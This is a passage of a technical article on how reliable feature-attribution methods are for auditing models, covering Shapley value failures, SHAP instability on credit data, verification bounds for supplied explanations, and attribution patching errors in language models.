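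Shapley values can mislead even when a model predicts a quantity, so the problem doesn't arise only from averaging class labels as if they were numbers. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives an example in which a model predicts a number from two features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is 1 + 2α if feature 2 is 1, and 1 − 6α if feature 2 is 0. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 has a Shapley value of zero and feature 2, which is irrelevant, has a Shapley value of α. Since α can be any number except zero, the irrelevant feature's attribution can be arbitrarily large. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that similar cases exist among functions with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs, for every even number of features from four upwards.

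These proofs show that misleading cases exist, but they don't measure how common those cases are in trained models. Part of the disagreement is also about what an explanation should measure. A Shapley value measures how far a feature moved the output from the average, and feature 3 did move it. An auditor who wants to know whether changing feature 3 alone would alter this prediction needs a different measure.

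### Changing the value function

The Shapley formula only averages what the value function *v* supplies. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) therefore attributes the problem to the choice of *v*, and replaces *v* while keeping the formula. Marques-Silva and colleagues built this change into a tool called nuSHAP in 2025. Its value function is 1 if fixing the coalition's features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the three-feature example, *v* is 1 for exactly the four coalitions that contain feature 1, so feature 1 gets an attribution of 1 and the other two features get 0.

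Adding an irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Its attribution is exactly zero in every sampled ordering, so sampling error cannot make it look important. But an unlucky sample can also give a relevant feature zero, so the repair doesn't remove false negatives.

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is also hard, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible input. For large models nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs, and Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the result is then accurate to the data but not necessarily to the model. Sampling can therefore undo the repair. Suppose the sample for the three-feature classifier lacks the two inputs with feature 1 at 0 and feature 3 at 2. Every remaining input with feature 3 at 2 gives class 1, so feature 3 now looks sufficient too, and features 1 and 3 get 0.5 each.

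Even with a complete check, a set of features is either sufficient or not, with no degrees in between. If a large enough change to any single feature can flip a network's prediction, only the full set of features is sufficient, and each of the *d* features gets a score of 1/*d*. These scores are correct, but an auditor can't use them to tell which features matter most.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, with a score of 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no overlap. The average score was 0.84 on the Iris flower dataset, 0.37 on the Adult income dataset and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all the tests. But that conclusion assumes nuSHAP's ranking is the right one. We should expect two methods that measure different things to disagree, and the comparison can't show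 which one an auditor needs.

### Zero on every record

A model can use a feature even if that feature's attribution is zero for every applicant in the dataset. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example in which the data lie on a ring in two dimensions. The exact SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point on the ring, although the output clearly varies with feature 1.

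The calculation fills in absent features with values from other records, so it runs the model on points off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose the model's outputs at those points so that the contributions cancel.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a remedy that takes almost no extra computation. The auditor shuffles each column of the dataset separately, which keeps each feature's distribution but breaks the links between features, and then computes SHAP values on the shuffled records. The researchers prove that if a feature's value is zero for every combination that shuffling could produce, the output doesn't depend on that feature for any of those combinations. They also prove that if the average size of a feature's values is small, dropping the feature changes the output little. The result also holds for Kernel SHAP, even when its estimates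 aren't close to the true Shapley values.

The test is useful to an auditor who wants to report that a hiring model ignores ethnicity. It is conservative, because a model that reacts to ethnicity only for applicants who could not exist will also get a non-zero value. It doesn't rule out discrimination through a proxy such as postcode.

### Small changes to one feature

People often want an explanation to predict what a change would do. An applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and an auditor may ask whether the score reacts to a feature it should ignore. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that a large family of methods can do no better than guessing at such questions.

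The family contains every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output over the background data, as Shapley values do. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of one-feature functions, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

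Suppose a credit model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 0.5. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score over the background data. If the score rises steeply with income near this applicant but the average is 0.5, the attribution is 0. If the score is flat near the applicant but the average is 0.2, the attribution is 0.3. An auditor who takes a larger attribution as a sign of greater sensitivity would wrongly conclude that the score is more sensitive to this applicant's income in the second case. Changing the model only for applicants with very different incomes can produce any attribution without affecting how the model behaves near this one.

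The theorem makes this general. Take any two ways the model might respond to a feature near the input, such as rising and falling, and any rule for choosing between them from the attributions. Let the rule's sensitivity be its chance of detecting one of the behaviours in the hardest model that has it, and its specificity the chance of correctly rejecting it in the hardest model that has the other. Then

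$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

and a coin flip already achieves 1. The proof needs a continuous feature, some background data outside the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, meet the last condition. Linear models don't, and attributions identify their behaviour correctly. The theorem as stated also leaves out decision trees, whose outputs move in steps, but the income example works just as well with steps.

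Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two audit questions. The first, recourse, is whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the outcome. The second is whether the output reacts to a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For small enough changes, the plain gradient answers the second question correctly, even though SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail.

Trained models may be better behaved than a worst-case theorem implies, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem is wider. For a simple family of one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and moved single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all tests.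 Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images. These experiments used sampled SHAP values, so some of SHAP's failure could be due to sampling error, which the theorem excludes.

The alternative is to run the model on the changed inputs. If the output can't change faster than a known rate *L*, then *n* random changes of up to δ in one feature detect an effect of size ε with probability

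$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give more than 90%. For ten features that may only have an effect together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works best for an auditor who already has a particular feature in mind.

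### Two errors that pull against each other

Correlated features force a choice about what an absent feature should look like. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, take conditional SHAP, which respects the correlations, as the target and split the error of any estimate into two parts:

$$\hat\phi-\phi=\underbrace{(\hat\phi-\phi^{\infty})}_{\text{observation bias}}+\underbrace{(\phi^{\infty}-\phi)}_{\text{structural bias}}$$

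Here φ̂ is the attribution computed from the available records, φ<sup>∞</sup> is what the same method would give with unlimited records, and φ is the true value. Observation bias is a sampling error caused by having too few records, and is separate from the error of sampling coalitions. Structural bias is a specification error caused by wrong assumptions about how the features are related.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate each part with a two-feature example. In one, the model is 10*x*<sub>2</sub>, the features are independent with mean zero, and the dataset has 100 records. The record to explain is an outlier with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 5 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1. The simplest method estimates the average output given *x*<sub>1</sub> = 5 by averaging over the records with that value, but the outlier is the only one. The estimate is therefore 10, and the method gives half the credit to *x*<sub>1</sub>,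 which the model doesn't use.

In the other example, the features measure the same quantity in different units, with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 2*x*<sub>2</sub>, and the model is 10*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>. The table compares matching records with the common shortcut of assuming the features are independent. Each cell gives the attributions of *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, rounded for the outlier.

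| | Outlier | Same quantity twice |
|---|---|---|
| Match records | 5 and 5 | 10.5 and 10.5 |
| Assume independence | 0 and 10 | 20 and 1 |
| True conditional value | 0 and 10 | 10.5 and 10.5 |

Each method is right in one case and badly wrong in the other. An intermediate method would also count records that are similar to the one being explained. Accepting less similar records lowers observation bias because there is more data to average, but it raises structural bias because those records describe the applicant less well. Zhao and colleagues note that it is unclear how similar the records should be.

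The split depends on accepting the conditional target. An auditor who wants to know how the formula uses its inputs may prefer 20 and 1 in the right-hand column, because *x*<sub>1</sub> has ten times the weight of *x*<sub>2</sub>. But if the company rewrote the model as *x*<sub>1</sub> + 19*x*<sub>2</sub>, which gives identical outputs on all real data, the attributions would become 2 and 19.

Retraining can also change how a model's features rank. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. If two training runs produce models that rely on two interchangeable features in opposite orders, a faithful ranking of those features has to change between the models, so it can't be stable. Averaging attributions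 over many retrained models gives a stable result, but interchangeable features then tie, so the ranking is no longer complete. An auditor of one deployed model doesn't need stability, as long as the company doesn't keep using the audit after retraining the model.

### Checking someone else's explanations

So far the auditor has computed the explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how much an auditor can verify when the company supplies both the decisions and the explanations. The auditor receives a random set of records, with the model's yes-or-no decision and a local explanation for each. Each explanation consists of a region *R* around the record and a simple classifier *g* that should imitate the model *f* inside *R*. LIME and gradient methods roughly fit this description, with a linear *g*.

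The local loss of an explanation is the chance that *g* and *f* disagree on a random data point in the region:

$$\Pr\bigl[g(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R\bigr]$$

The locality λ is the smallest share of the data that any region contains. The auditor picks a threshold γ for acceptable local loss and tries to estimate what share of the explanations have a higher loss.

To test an explanation, the auditor needs other records from its region, and these are rare when λ is small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method there are a classifier and a set of explanations on which it fails at least a third of the time, if the number of records is at most

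$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

where ε is the auditor's tolerance and *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> are constants. They also give a method that splits the records in two and uses one half to test the explanations of the other. Up to logarithmic factors, it succeeds with about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}$$

records. Both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, but they are far apart in practice. For a locality of one in a billion, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the constants in the proof rule out audits with fewer than about 73,000 records, whereas the upper bound is around 10<sup>15</sup>.

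Even very simple data can produce regions this small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place a third of the data on each of three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions. The model answers "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere applies within a ball. If the ball is large, it includes so much of the curved surfaces that no flat boundary separates the answers well, so an accurate explanation needs a small ball, which contains very little data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3<sup>1−*d*</sup> of the data. In five dimensions, that is at most one record in 81. In 20, it is less than one in a billion, so the auditor would need over a billion records to expect even one in the region.

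These results don't cover Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a simple classifier to test inside it. That doesn't make Shapley values easier to verify. Passing the test isn't enough to justify trust, since an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead in other ways.

The other limit of the framework is that the auditor sees only random cases. An auditor who can choose inputs and run the model on them can draw points inside the region directly. Each point is either an agreement or a disagreement, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

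$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.05^2}\approx 738$$

About 740 queries are therefore enough to estimate one local loss to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of dimensions or the size of the region. Checking 740 explanations with joint 95% confidence takes about 2,060 queries each, or 1.5 million in total. Access to the model is thus far more useful than a larger set of past decisions, and whether auditors can get it is partly a legal question.

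The 740 queries still have to be realistic, because local loss is defined over the data distribution. If a region holds a billionth of the data, the auditor may have no real examples from it to imitate. Drawing points evenly across the region is easy, but it is another specification error, because it measures disagreement on inputs that may never occur.

### What explanations can save in queries

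If an auditor can query the model directly, explanations are worth having only if they reduce the number of queries needed. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies whether they do when the audit checks if any two inputs that differ only in a chosen feature, such as ethnicity, get different decisions.

The auditor can test random pairs without explanations. If more than 1% of all pairs get different decisions, about 300 random pairs will include at least one such pair with 95% probability. This works for any model, whatever its size. The test can show that the feature rarely matters, but not that it never does.

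A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that would have received the opposite decision. For a linear classifier, this input differs from the original in proportion to the model's weights. If the weights are 3 for income, 4 for savings and 0 for ethnicity, the counterfactual changes income and savings in the ratio 3 to 4 and leaves ethnicity unchanged. Yadav and colleagues prove that a single query can therefore establish with certainty either that ethnicity affects the model's decisions or that it has no effect. The auditor must already know that the model is linear, because a neural network's counterfactual can leave ethnicity unchanged for one input and change it for another.

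Other explanations reduce the number of queries by less. An anchor is a box of inputs around the record within which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, anchors add no information beyond the decisions, and the number of queries for a linear classifier still grows in proportion to the number of features. Yadav and colleagues found in experiments that typical anchors did reduce the number. When the explanation is the path a decision tree follows to each decision, the number of queries is proportional to the number of nodes in the worst case, but the average in their tests was considerably lower.

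The reduction in queries depends on the company answering truthfully. The single-query audit is especially vulnerable, because a company could pass it by returning a false counterfactual with ethnicity unchanged.

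## Measured errors on tabular decision models

Standard SHAP software can return a different explanation each time it runs, so even an honest company can hand over a misleading one. Hwang and colleagues measured how often this happens with models that classify people from credit, income and medical data. They ran the explainer five times on the same trained model and input, then compared all ten pairs of results.

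Hwang and colleagues trained a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, a simple neural network and a transformer adapted to tables on each of four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants, 16 features), Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, ten features), ACS Income (45,960 people in Virginia, eight features) and Diabetes (392 patients, eight features). The runs used different background sets of 100 training records, a size common in the official SHAP tutorials. Each run of Kernel SHAP evaluated up to 1,024 coalitions.

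The background records came either from random sampling or from one of several more careful samplers. One of these, CTE ("compress then explain"), picks 100 records that together resemble the whole training set. The table gives the results for the transformer. The leading feature is the one with the largest attribution, whether positive or negative.

| Dataset | Cases | Run pairs with different leading features (random / CTE) | Cases where the five runs didn't all agree (random / CTE) |
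|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% / 4.9% | 8.1% / 10.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% / 7.3% | 11.4% / 15.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% / 32.0% | 67.7% / 62.0% |

For about two-thirds of borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature differed among the five runs. CTE helped on this dataset but did slightly worse than random sampling on the two small ones.

On Give Me Some Credit, the runs disagreed because they used different background records, which the theoretical bounds on coalition sampling take as fixed. Evaluating more coalitions would not have helped, because each run already covered all 1,024. Increasing the number of background records from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of run pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. But explaining one borrower with 100 records took about ten seconds, so using 1,600 would take over two and a half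 minutes if the time grows in proportion.

German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, so the choice of coalitions also affects the explanation. Even with all 790 training records as background, the top three features differed in roughly 9% to 13% of run pairs for the two neural models. Diabetes has only 256 coalitions, and using every training record as background reduced the disagreement to about zero.

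Retraining the model also changed the explanations, and on the two small datasets it generally changed them more than redrawing the background did.

Hwang and colleagues also tested a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, and set the software to give only ten of them a non-zero attribution. Two runs for the same patient shared about five of those ten features. An auditor who saw only one run would therefore see an attribution of zero for about five features that the other run included.

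### Why small errors reorder the list

For one German Credit applicant, the transformer predicted a bad credit risk with 94% probability. The five runs gave these attributions.

| Feature | Median | Range | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 |
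| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 |

The median attributions for savings and the checking account differ by only 0.005, but each attribution varied by about 0.04 between runs, so their order is mostly due to chance. No two runs had the same top three features. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

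Many of these changes would barely affect the usual measure of disagreement, which is the Euclidean distance between two lists of attributions (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). Suppose two features have attributions of 0.020 and 0.018 in one run and swap values in the next. The leading feature has changed, but the distance is less than 0.003.

Hwang and colleagues counted a distance as large if it exceeded the typical distance between two random lists that each spread a total of 0.4 over the features. For ten features, their formula gives a threshold of at least about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, no pair of runs for either neural model reached 0.125, although the transformer's leading feature kept changing.

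Explanations generally varied more for predictions between 0.4 and 0.6. But on Give Me Some Credit, the rankings for predictions below 0.1 or above 0.9 varied as much or more for several types of model. An auditor who reran only the borderline cases could therefore miss unstable explanations of confident predictions.

One possible reason is that only 6.7% of the borrowers in that dataset got into serious arrears. If the average prediction is 0.067 and a borrower's predicted risk is 0.03, the ten attributions sum to −0.037, so they may well all be small and close together. Hwang and colleagues also suggest that flat attributions explain the result, but their comparison can't establish whether the rarity of arrears is the cause.

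### Reruns that agree on the wrong answer

K-means clustering seems to solve the problem. It sorts the training records into 100 clusters and uses one representative of each as background data, which Kernel SHAP weights by cluster size. The clusters are much the same every time, so the reruns mostly agree.

Hwang and colleagues compared approximate explanations with a reference explanation that used the full training set as background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons with a K-means background, 16% with CTE and 6% with random sampling. Across the five types of model, the average distance from the reference ranged from 0.026 to 0.051 with K-means and from 0.006 to 0.010 with random sampling.

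Random backgrounds therefore gave explanations that varied from run to run but stayed fairly close to the reference, while K-means gave consistent explanations that were further away. Rerunning the explainer reveals only the variation between runs, so an auditor who chose the method with the most consistent reruns would have picked the least accurate one here.

The K-means representatives are cluster averages, with each value rounded to the nearest value that occurs in the data. Suppose nine borrowers in a cluster have no late payments and the tenth has three. The average is 0.3, which rounds to zero, so late payments disappear from that part of the background. This is a specification error if the auditor wants attributions relative to the real population of borrowers.

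The reference explanations cover every coalition for the datasets with up to ten features, but the one for German Credit is also an approximation. For the neural networks, the sampled and reference explanations came from separate runs whose model outputs didn't always match. The outputs differed by as much as 0.216 for the transformer on Give Me Some Credit, so some of the distance between the explanations may be unrelated to the background. The tree models don't have this problem, so the decision tree provides the best evidence against K-means.

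### Would the audit verdict change?

The study measures how large the errors are and how often they occur, but its results can't be used to determine how often the errors would change an audit's verdict, because that depends on the auditor's question.

With random backgrounds on Give Me Some Credit, the average distance from the reference was at most 0.010, and the error in any single attribution can't exceed the distance for that explanation. If an auditor needs to know whether a feature contributes less than 0.05, one run will usually give the right answer unless the attribution is close to that limit. One run isn't enough to check that the company told a borrower the main reason for a refusal, because for the transformer a second run would rank a different feature first about two times in five.

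Hwang and colleagues chose the settings of their random baselines to roughly match the variation they observed, so the share of run pairs above a threshold partly reflects that choice. I would give more weight to how often the leading feature changed, because that doesn't depend on any threshold.

The study recommends reporting the median and range of each attribution over several runs, along with how often each feature ranks in the top three. Five runs take five times as much computation as one. The study did not test whether people who read such a report make better decisions.

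### Benchmarks with known answers

A researcher can also generate the data from a formula and so know in advance which features matter. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, did this for three classification tasks with 20 features each. In the linear task, the class depends on weighted sums of five features. The sparse task also uses five features, but with squares, sines and one product. The interaction task uses six features, mostly multiplied in pairs. In each task, the remaining features are noise.

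Katakam trained a neural network on each task and compared five explanation methods. One of them, the new method AGOP-IxG, multiplies inputs by slopes, as the simpler gradient methods do, but first filters the slopes to keep the directions in which the model's output varies most over the training data. The first figure in each cell is the share of the most important features that the method also ranked at the top. The second is the share of total attribution that the method assigned to noise features.

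| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 90% / 7% | 51% / 24% | 52% / 40% |
| LIME | 92% / 17% | 42% / 62% | 37% / 63% |
| SHAP | 80% / 16% | 52% / 41% | 48% / 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 69% / 25% | 44% / 45% | 46% / 53% |
| Input × gradient | 64% / 30% | 44% / 46% | 47% / 54% |

No method was best at identifying important features in all three tasks. LIME identified the most in the linear task and the fewest in the other two. SHAP scored 0.001 higher than AGOP-IxG in the sparse task, but AGOP-IxG scored higher in the interaction task. AGOP-IxG also gave the least attribution to noise in all three tasks.

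These figures are harder to interpret than they look because the correct answers describe the formula, not the network. In the sparse and interaction tasks, the networks matched the labels of every training example, including the randomly perturbed ones, but of only about 85% of new examples. Such a network may use some of the noise features, in which case a faithful explanation should report them.

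The last row of the table supports this reading. The benchmark defines the correct attribution as the input times the slope of the formula. Input × gradient computes almost the same product for the network, without sampling, so its poor results must come mainly from differences between the network and the formula. The definition may also favour AGOP-IxG, which is a filtered version of the same product.

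Katakam also ran a retraining test on two real datasets, Adult Income and Credit Card Default. The test replaces each method's top-ranked features with their averages, retrains the model, and measures how much accuracy falls. All five methods scored about 0.4, within 0.01 of one another. On Adult Income, removing the top 5% to 10% of features slightly raised accuracy for four of the five methods, from 81.5% to about 82%. Katakam suggests that the retrained model switched to correlated features with the same information. The test therefore provides little evidence about which explanation was right for the original model.

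*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the gap between formula and network by including handcrafted models, whose workings are known, and runs the same tests on trained models. Many older benchmarks can't test explanations of individual decisions. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) notes that some provide only a correct overall ranking of the features, whereas in a non-linear model a feature's contribution can differ between applicants.

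### Errors against exact Shapley values

The cleanest way to measure approximation error is to compare the estimates with exact Shapley values for the same model and background data. Musco and Witter did this for a tree model of the Adult income data, using ten coalition evaluations per feature. The typical error, as a share of the magnitude of the full Shapley vector, was 24% for basic Kernel SHAP, 10% for the optimised version in the SHAP library and 6% for Leverage SHAP. On NHANES, a US health survey, the errors were 23%, 8% and 7%.

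Error falls as the number of evaluations grows, but the average can hide some very inaccurate explanations. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) tested estimators on a causal variant of the Shapley value. Doubling the number of evaluations cut the mean relative squared error of Leverage SHAP from 0.15 to 0.058. With the smaller number, the median was 0.008, so a minority of explanations with large errors must account for most of the mean. An auditor checking the explanation for a single refusal can't tell whether it is one of them.

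Results from tree models don't always carry over to neural networks. Fumagalli and colleagues tested an estimator that assumes no interaction involves five or more features. On a tree model for breast cancer data, its mean squared error was less than a sixth of that of their own method, OddSHAP. On a neural network that classifies film reviews, its error was about 35 times that of OddSHAP.

Until recently, nobody could check this on neural networks with more than about 20 features. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, managed it by treating many coalitions at once. Their algorithm works as follows:

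1. Take all coalitions as one group and compute limits that the network's output can't exceed for any of them.
2. Turn these limits into a lower and an upper bound on each Shapley value, using the group's total weight in the Shapley formula.
3. Split the group into coalitions with and without some feature, and compute tighter limits for each half.
4. Keep splitting the groups that contribute most to the uncertainty until the bounds are close enough or meet.

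If the network is linear within a group of coalitions, the upper and lower bounds for that group are immediately equal, so the algorithm doesn't have to evaluate each coalition separately.

For a credit-default network with 23 features, listing every coalition used up the graphics processor's memory, while the new algorithm computed the exact values in a median of 133 seconds. Boetius and colleagues also ran Kernel SHAP 100 times on this dataset, with as many samples as fitted in memory. The 100 runs took 123 seconds, and the estimates were still less accurate. A single run is much faster but doesn't show how large its error is. An auditor who plans to estimate the error from 100 reruns could compute the exact values in about the same time.

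Exact values also let Boetius and colleagues compare the estimators on larger problems. Leverage SHAP again beat Kernel SHAP. The corrected tree surrogate, which did very well on tree models, gave good results for neural networks on some datasets and poor results on others.

The networks in these tests were small. The credit-default network had three layers of 64 units. The algorithm couldn't produce tight bounds on three other datasets, each with fewer than 60 features. The 133-second result is exact only for the 100 background records used.

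## Measured errors inside language models

Language models are far too large for the algorithm that Boetius and colleagues used to compute exact Shapley values, so researchers usually compare fast explanations of a model's internals with the results of activation patching. Patching can miss backup components, but it measures the effect of a real change to the model.

### The slope and what it leaves out

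Let *a* be the activity of one component on the original prompt, and let δ be the change that would bring it to its value on another prompt. *M* is a score read off the model's output, such as the log-probability of the correct next word. Activation patching measures

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a)$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor series:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

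Taylor's theorem also describes the error:

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\,\delta+\Phi(\delta)$$

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *M*, which describes how the slope changes, and Φ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of δ.

Suppose the output follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*a*</sup>), where *a* is the component's value, and patching moves *a* from −10 to 10. The output goes from almost 0 to almost 1, so the true effect is about 1. But the slope at −10 is 0.000045, and multiplying it by the change of 20 gives an estimate of 0.0009. An auditor who relied on the estimate would dismiss a component that completely controls the output.

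Some common choices of the score *M*, such as KL divergence, make every estimate zero. KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It is zero before any change and can't be negative, so the starting point is a minimum and the slope there is zero for every component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) therefore uses task-specific scores instead.

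### Poor estimates that found good circuits

Syed and colleagues looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They described each circuit as a list of edges, the connections between components. For a small model that completes Python documentation, they computed each edge's exact effect and a fast estimate of it. The R² between the two was 0.27, so the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects. The estimates were also about twice as large as they should have been.

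Even so, the estimates were good at finding circuits. Syed and colleagues tested them on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already mapped by hand, keeping the edges with the largest estimates and comparing them with the known circuit. Overall, this worked better than ACDC, an automated method based on activation patching, although ACDC did better on one task.

These results are compatible because finding a circuit only requires ranking the important edges above a cut-off, not measuring their exact sizes. The comparison is also noisy because circuits mapped by hand are imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend using the fast estimate to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. This is efficient for a researcher who wants to find the main mechanism, but riskier for an auditor who needs to show that something is absent, because nobody tests the discarded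 edges again.

### Errors on the components that matter most

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to nine billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, they averaged the absolute errors of the estimates and divided by the range of the true effects. This error ranged from 7% to 69%. The next lowest figure after 7% was 15%, and the 7% comes from a task on which most of the comparison methods couldn't run because of how the model splits numbers into tokens.

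The table shows seven of the 14 combinations, along with two corrections explained below. In the names task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the years task, it has to complete a year so that it comes after the one in the prompt. In the facts task, it has to supply simple facts.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
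|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| GPT-2, years | 44% | 34% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 61% | 57% | 57% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 69% | 66% | 64% |

Attribution patching is much more accurate on a typical component. The median relative error was 4% across about 21,000 measurements of attention heads (the components that move information between words) in Pythia-410M. The average error over all heads can therefore be low even when the estimates for the most important heads are poor.

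For example, a GPT-2 head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect of the model's 144 heads in the names task. The estimate of its effect was 4.4 times too small, which placed it 27th.

Yet the 20 heads with the largest estimates included 19 of the 20 with the largest true effects. The only one missing was the repeated-word head, which had the seventh-largest true effect. A researcher could fairly report that the fast method recovered 95% of the important heads, but an auditor could also fairly object to that omission.

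The overlap was lower elsewhere. For GPT-2 on the years task, attribution patching found an average of 70% of the top five heads and 49% of the top 20. For Llama-3.1-8B on the facts task, it found 46% of the top five.

### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang found that the estimates get much worse, with errors above 750%, when the missing second-order term is estimated from the curve of the component's own activation function. The correct term depends on the curvature of the whole path from the component through the rest of the network to the output. The two curvatures differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated.

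Their correction adds ½δ<sup>T</sup>*H*δ, computed for the whole network. Storing all of *H* would take too much memory, but computing the product *H*δ needs only one more backward pass. On Pythia-410M, the correction reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.4% to 1.0%. The earlier fixes by Kramár and colleagues, which Zhang and Wang reimplemented from the published description, reduced it to 2.9%.

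The correction still relies on the slope and curvature at a single point. In the S-shaped example, it raises the estimate from 0.0009 to 0.01, but the true effect is about 1. Splitting the change into five equal steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at each gives 0.86. For a smooth function, the bound on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps.

The same thing happened with Pythia-410M on the names task. The one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error, while the five-step version reduced it below its original level. On the facts task, neither version reduced the error much. Integrated Gradients, applied to each head separately with ten steps, did no better, even though it would recover the exact effect with enough steps.

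For GPT-2, the one-step correction increases the time per prompt from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds. For Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang needed between 2.4 and 28.7 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the task. They estimated that Integrated Gradients would take about 25 days per task, because ten steps for each of 1,024 heads require 10,240 backward passes per prompt.

Exact patching takes only one run per attention head, or 1,024 runs per prompt. At the same speed, that would take at most two and a half days, so an auditor who only cares about attention heads may not need estimates. Estimates are much easier to justify for individual neurons, because Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 of them for every token in the prompt.

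### A warning light for bad estimates

The second-order term can also show which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A low reliability score means that the curvature barely changes the estimate, so a high score suggests that the estimate is unreliable. The score is 10 in the S-shaped example and was 1.32 for the repeated-word head. Zhang and Wang suggest checking components that score above 0.3.

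On 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, meaning those off by more than half. Of the flagged components, 36% had bad estimates. These figures imply that about 160 of every 1,000 components have bad estimates. The threshold flags 400 components, including about 144 of the bad ones, and leaves about 18 bad ones among the 600 it does not flag.

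An auditor could measure the 400 flagged components exactly and save 60% of the work. About 3% of the estimates for the other 600 would be wrong by more than half, with no warning. That error rate may be acceptable when searching for the main mechanism, but not when claiming that none of the 600 components matters.

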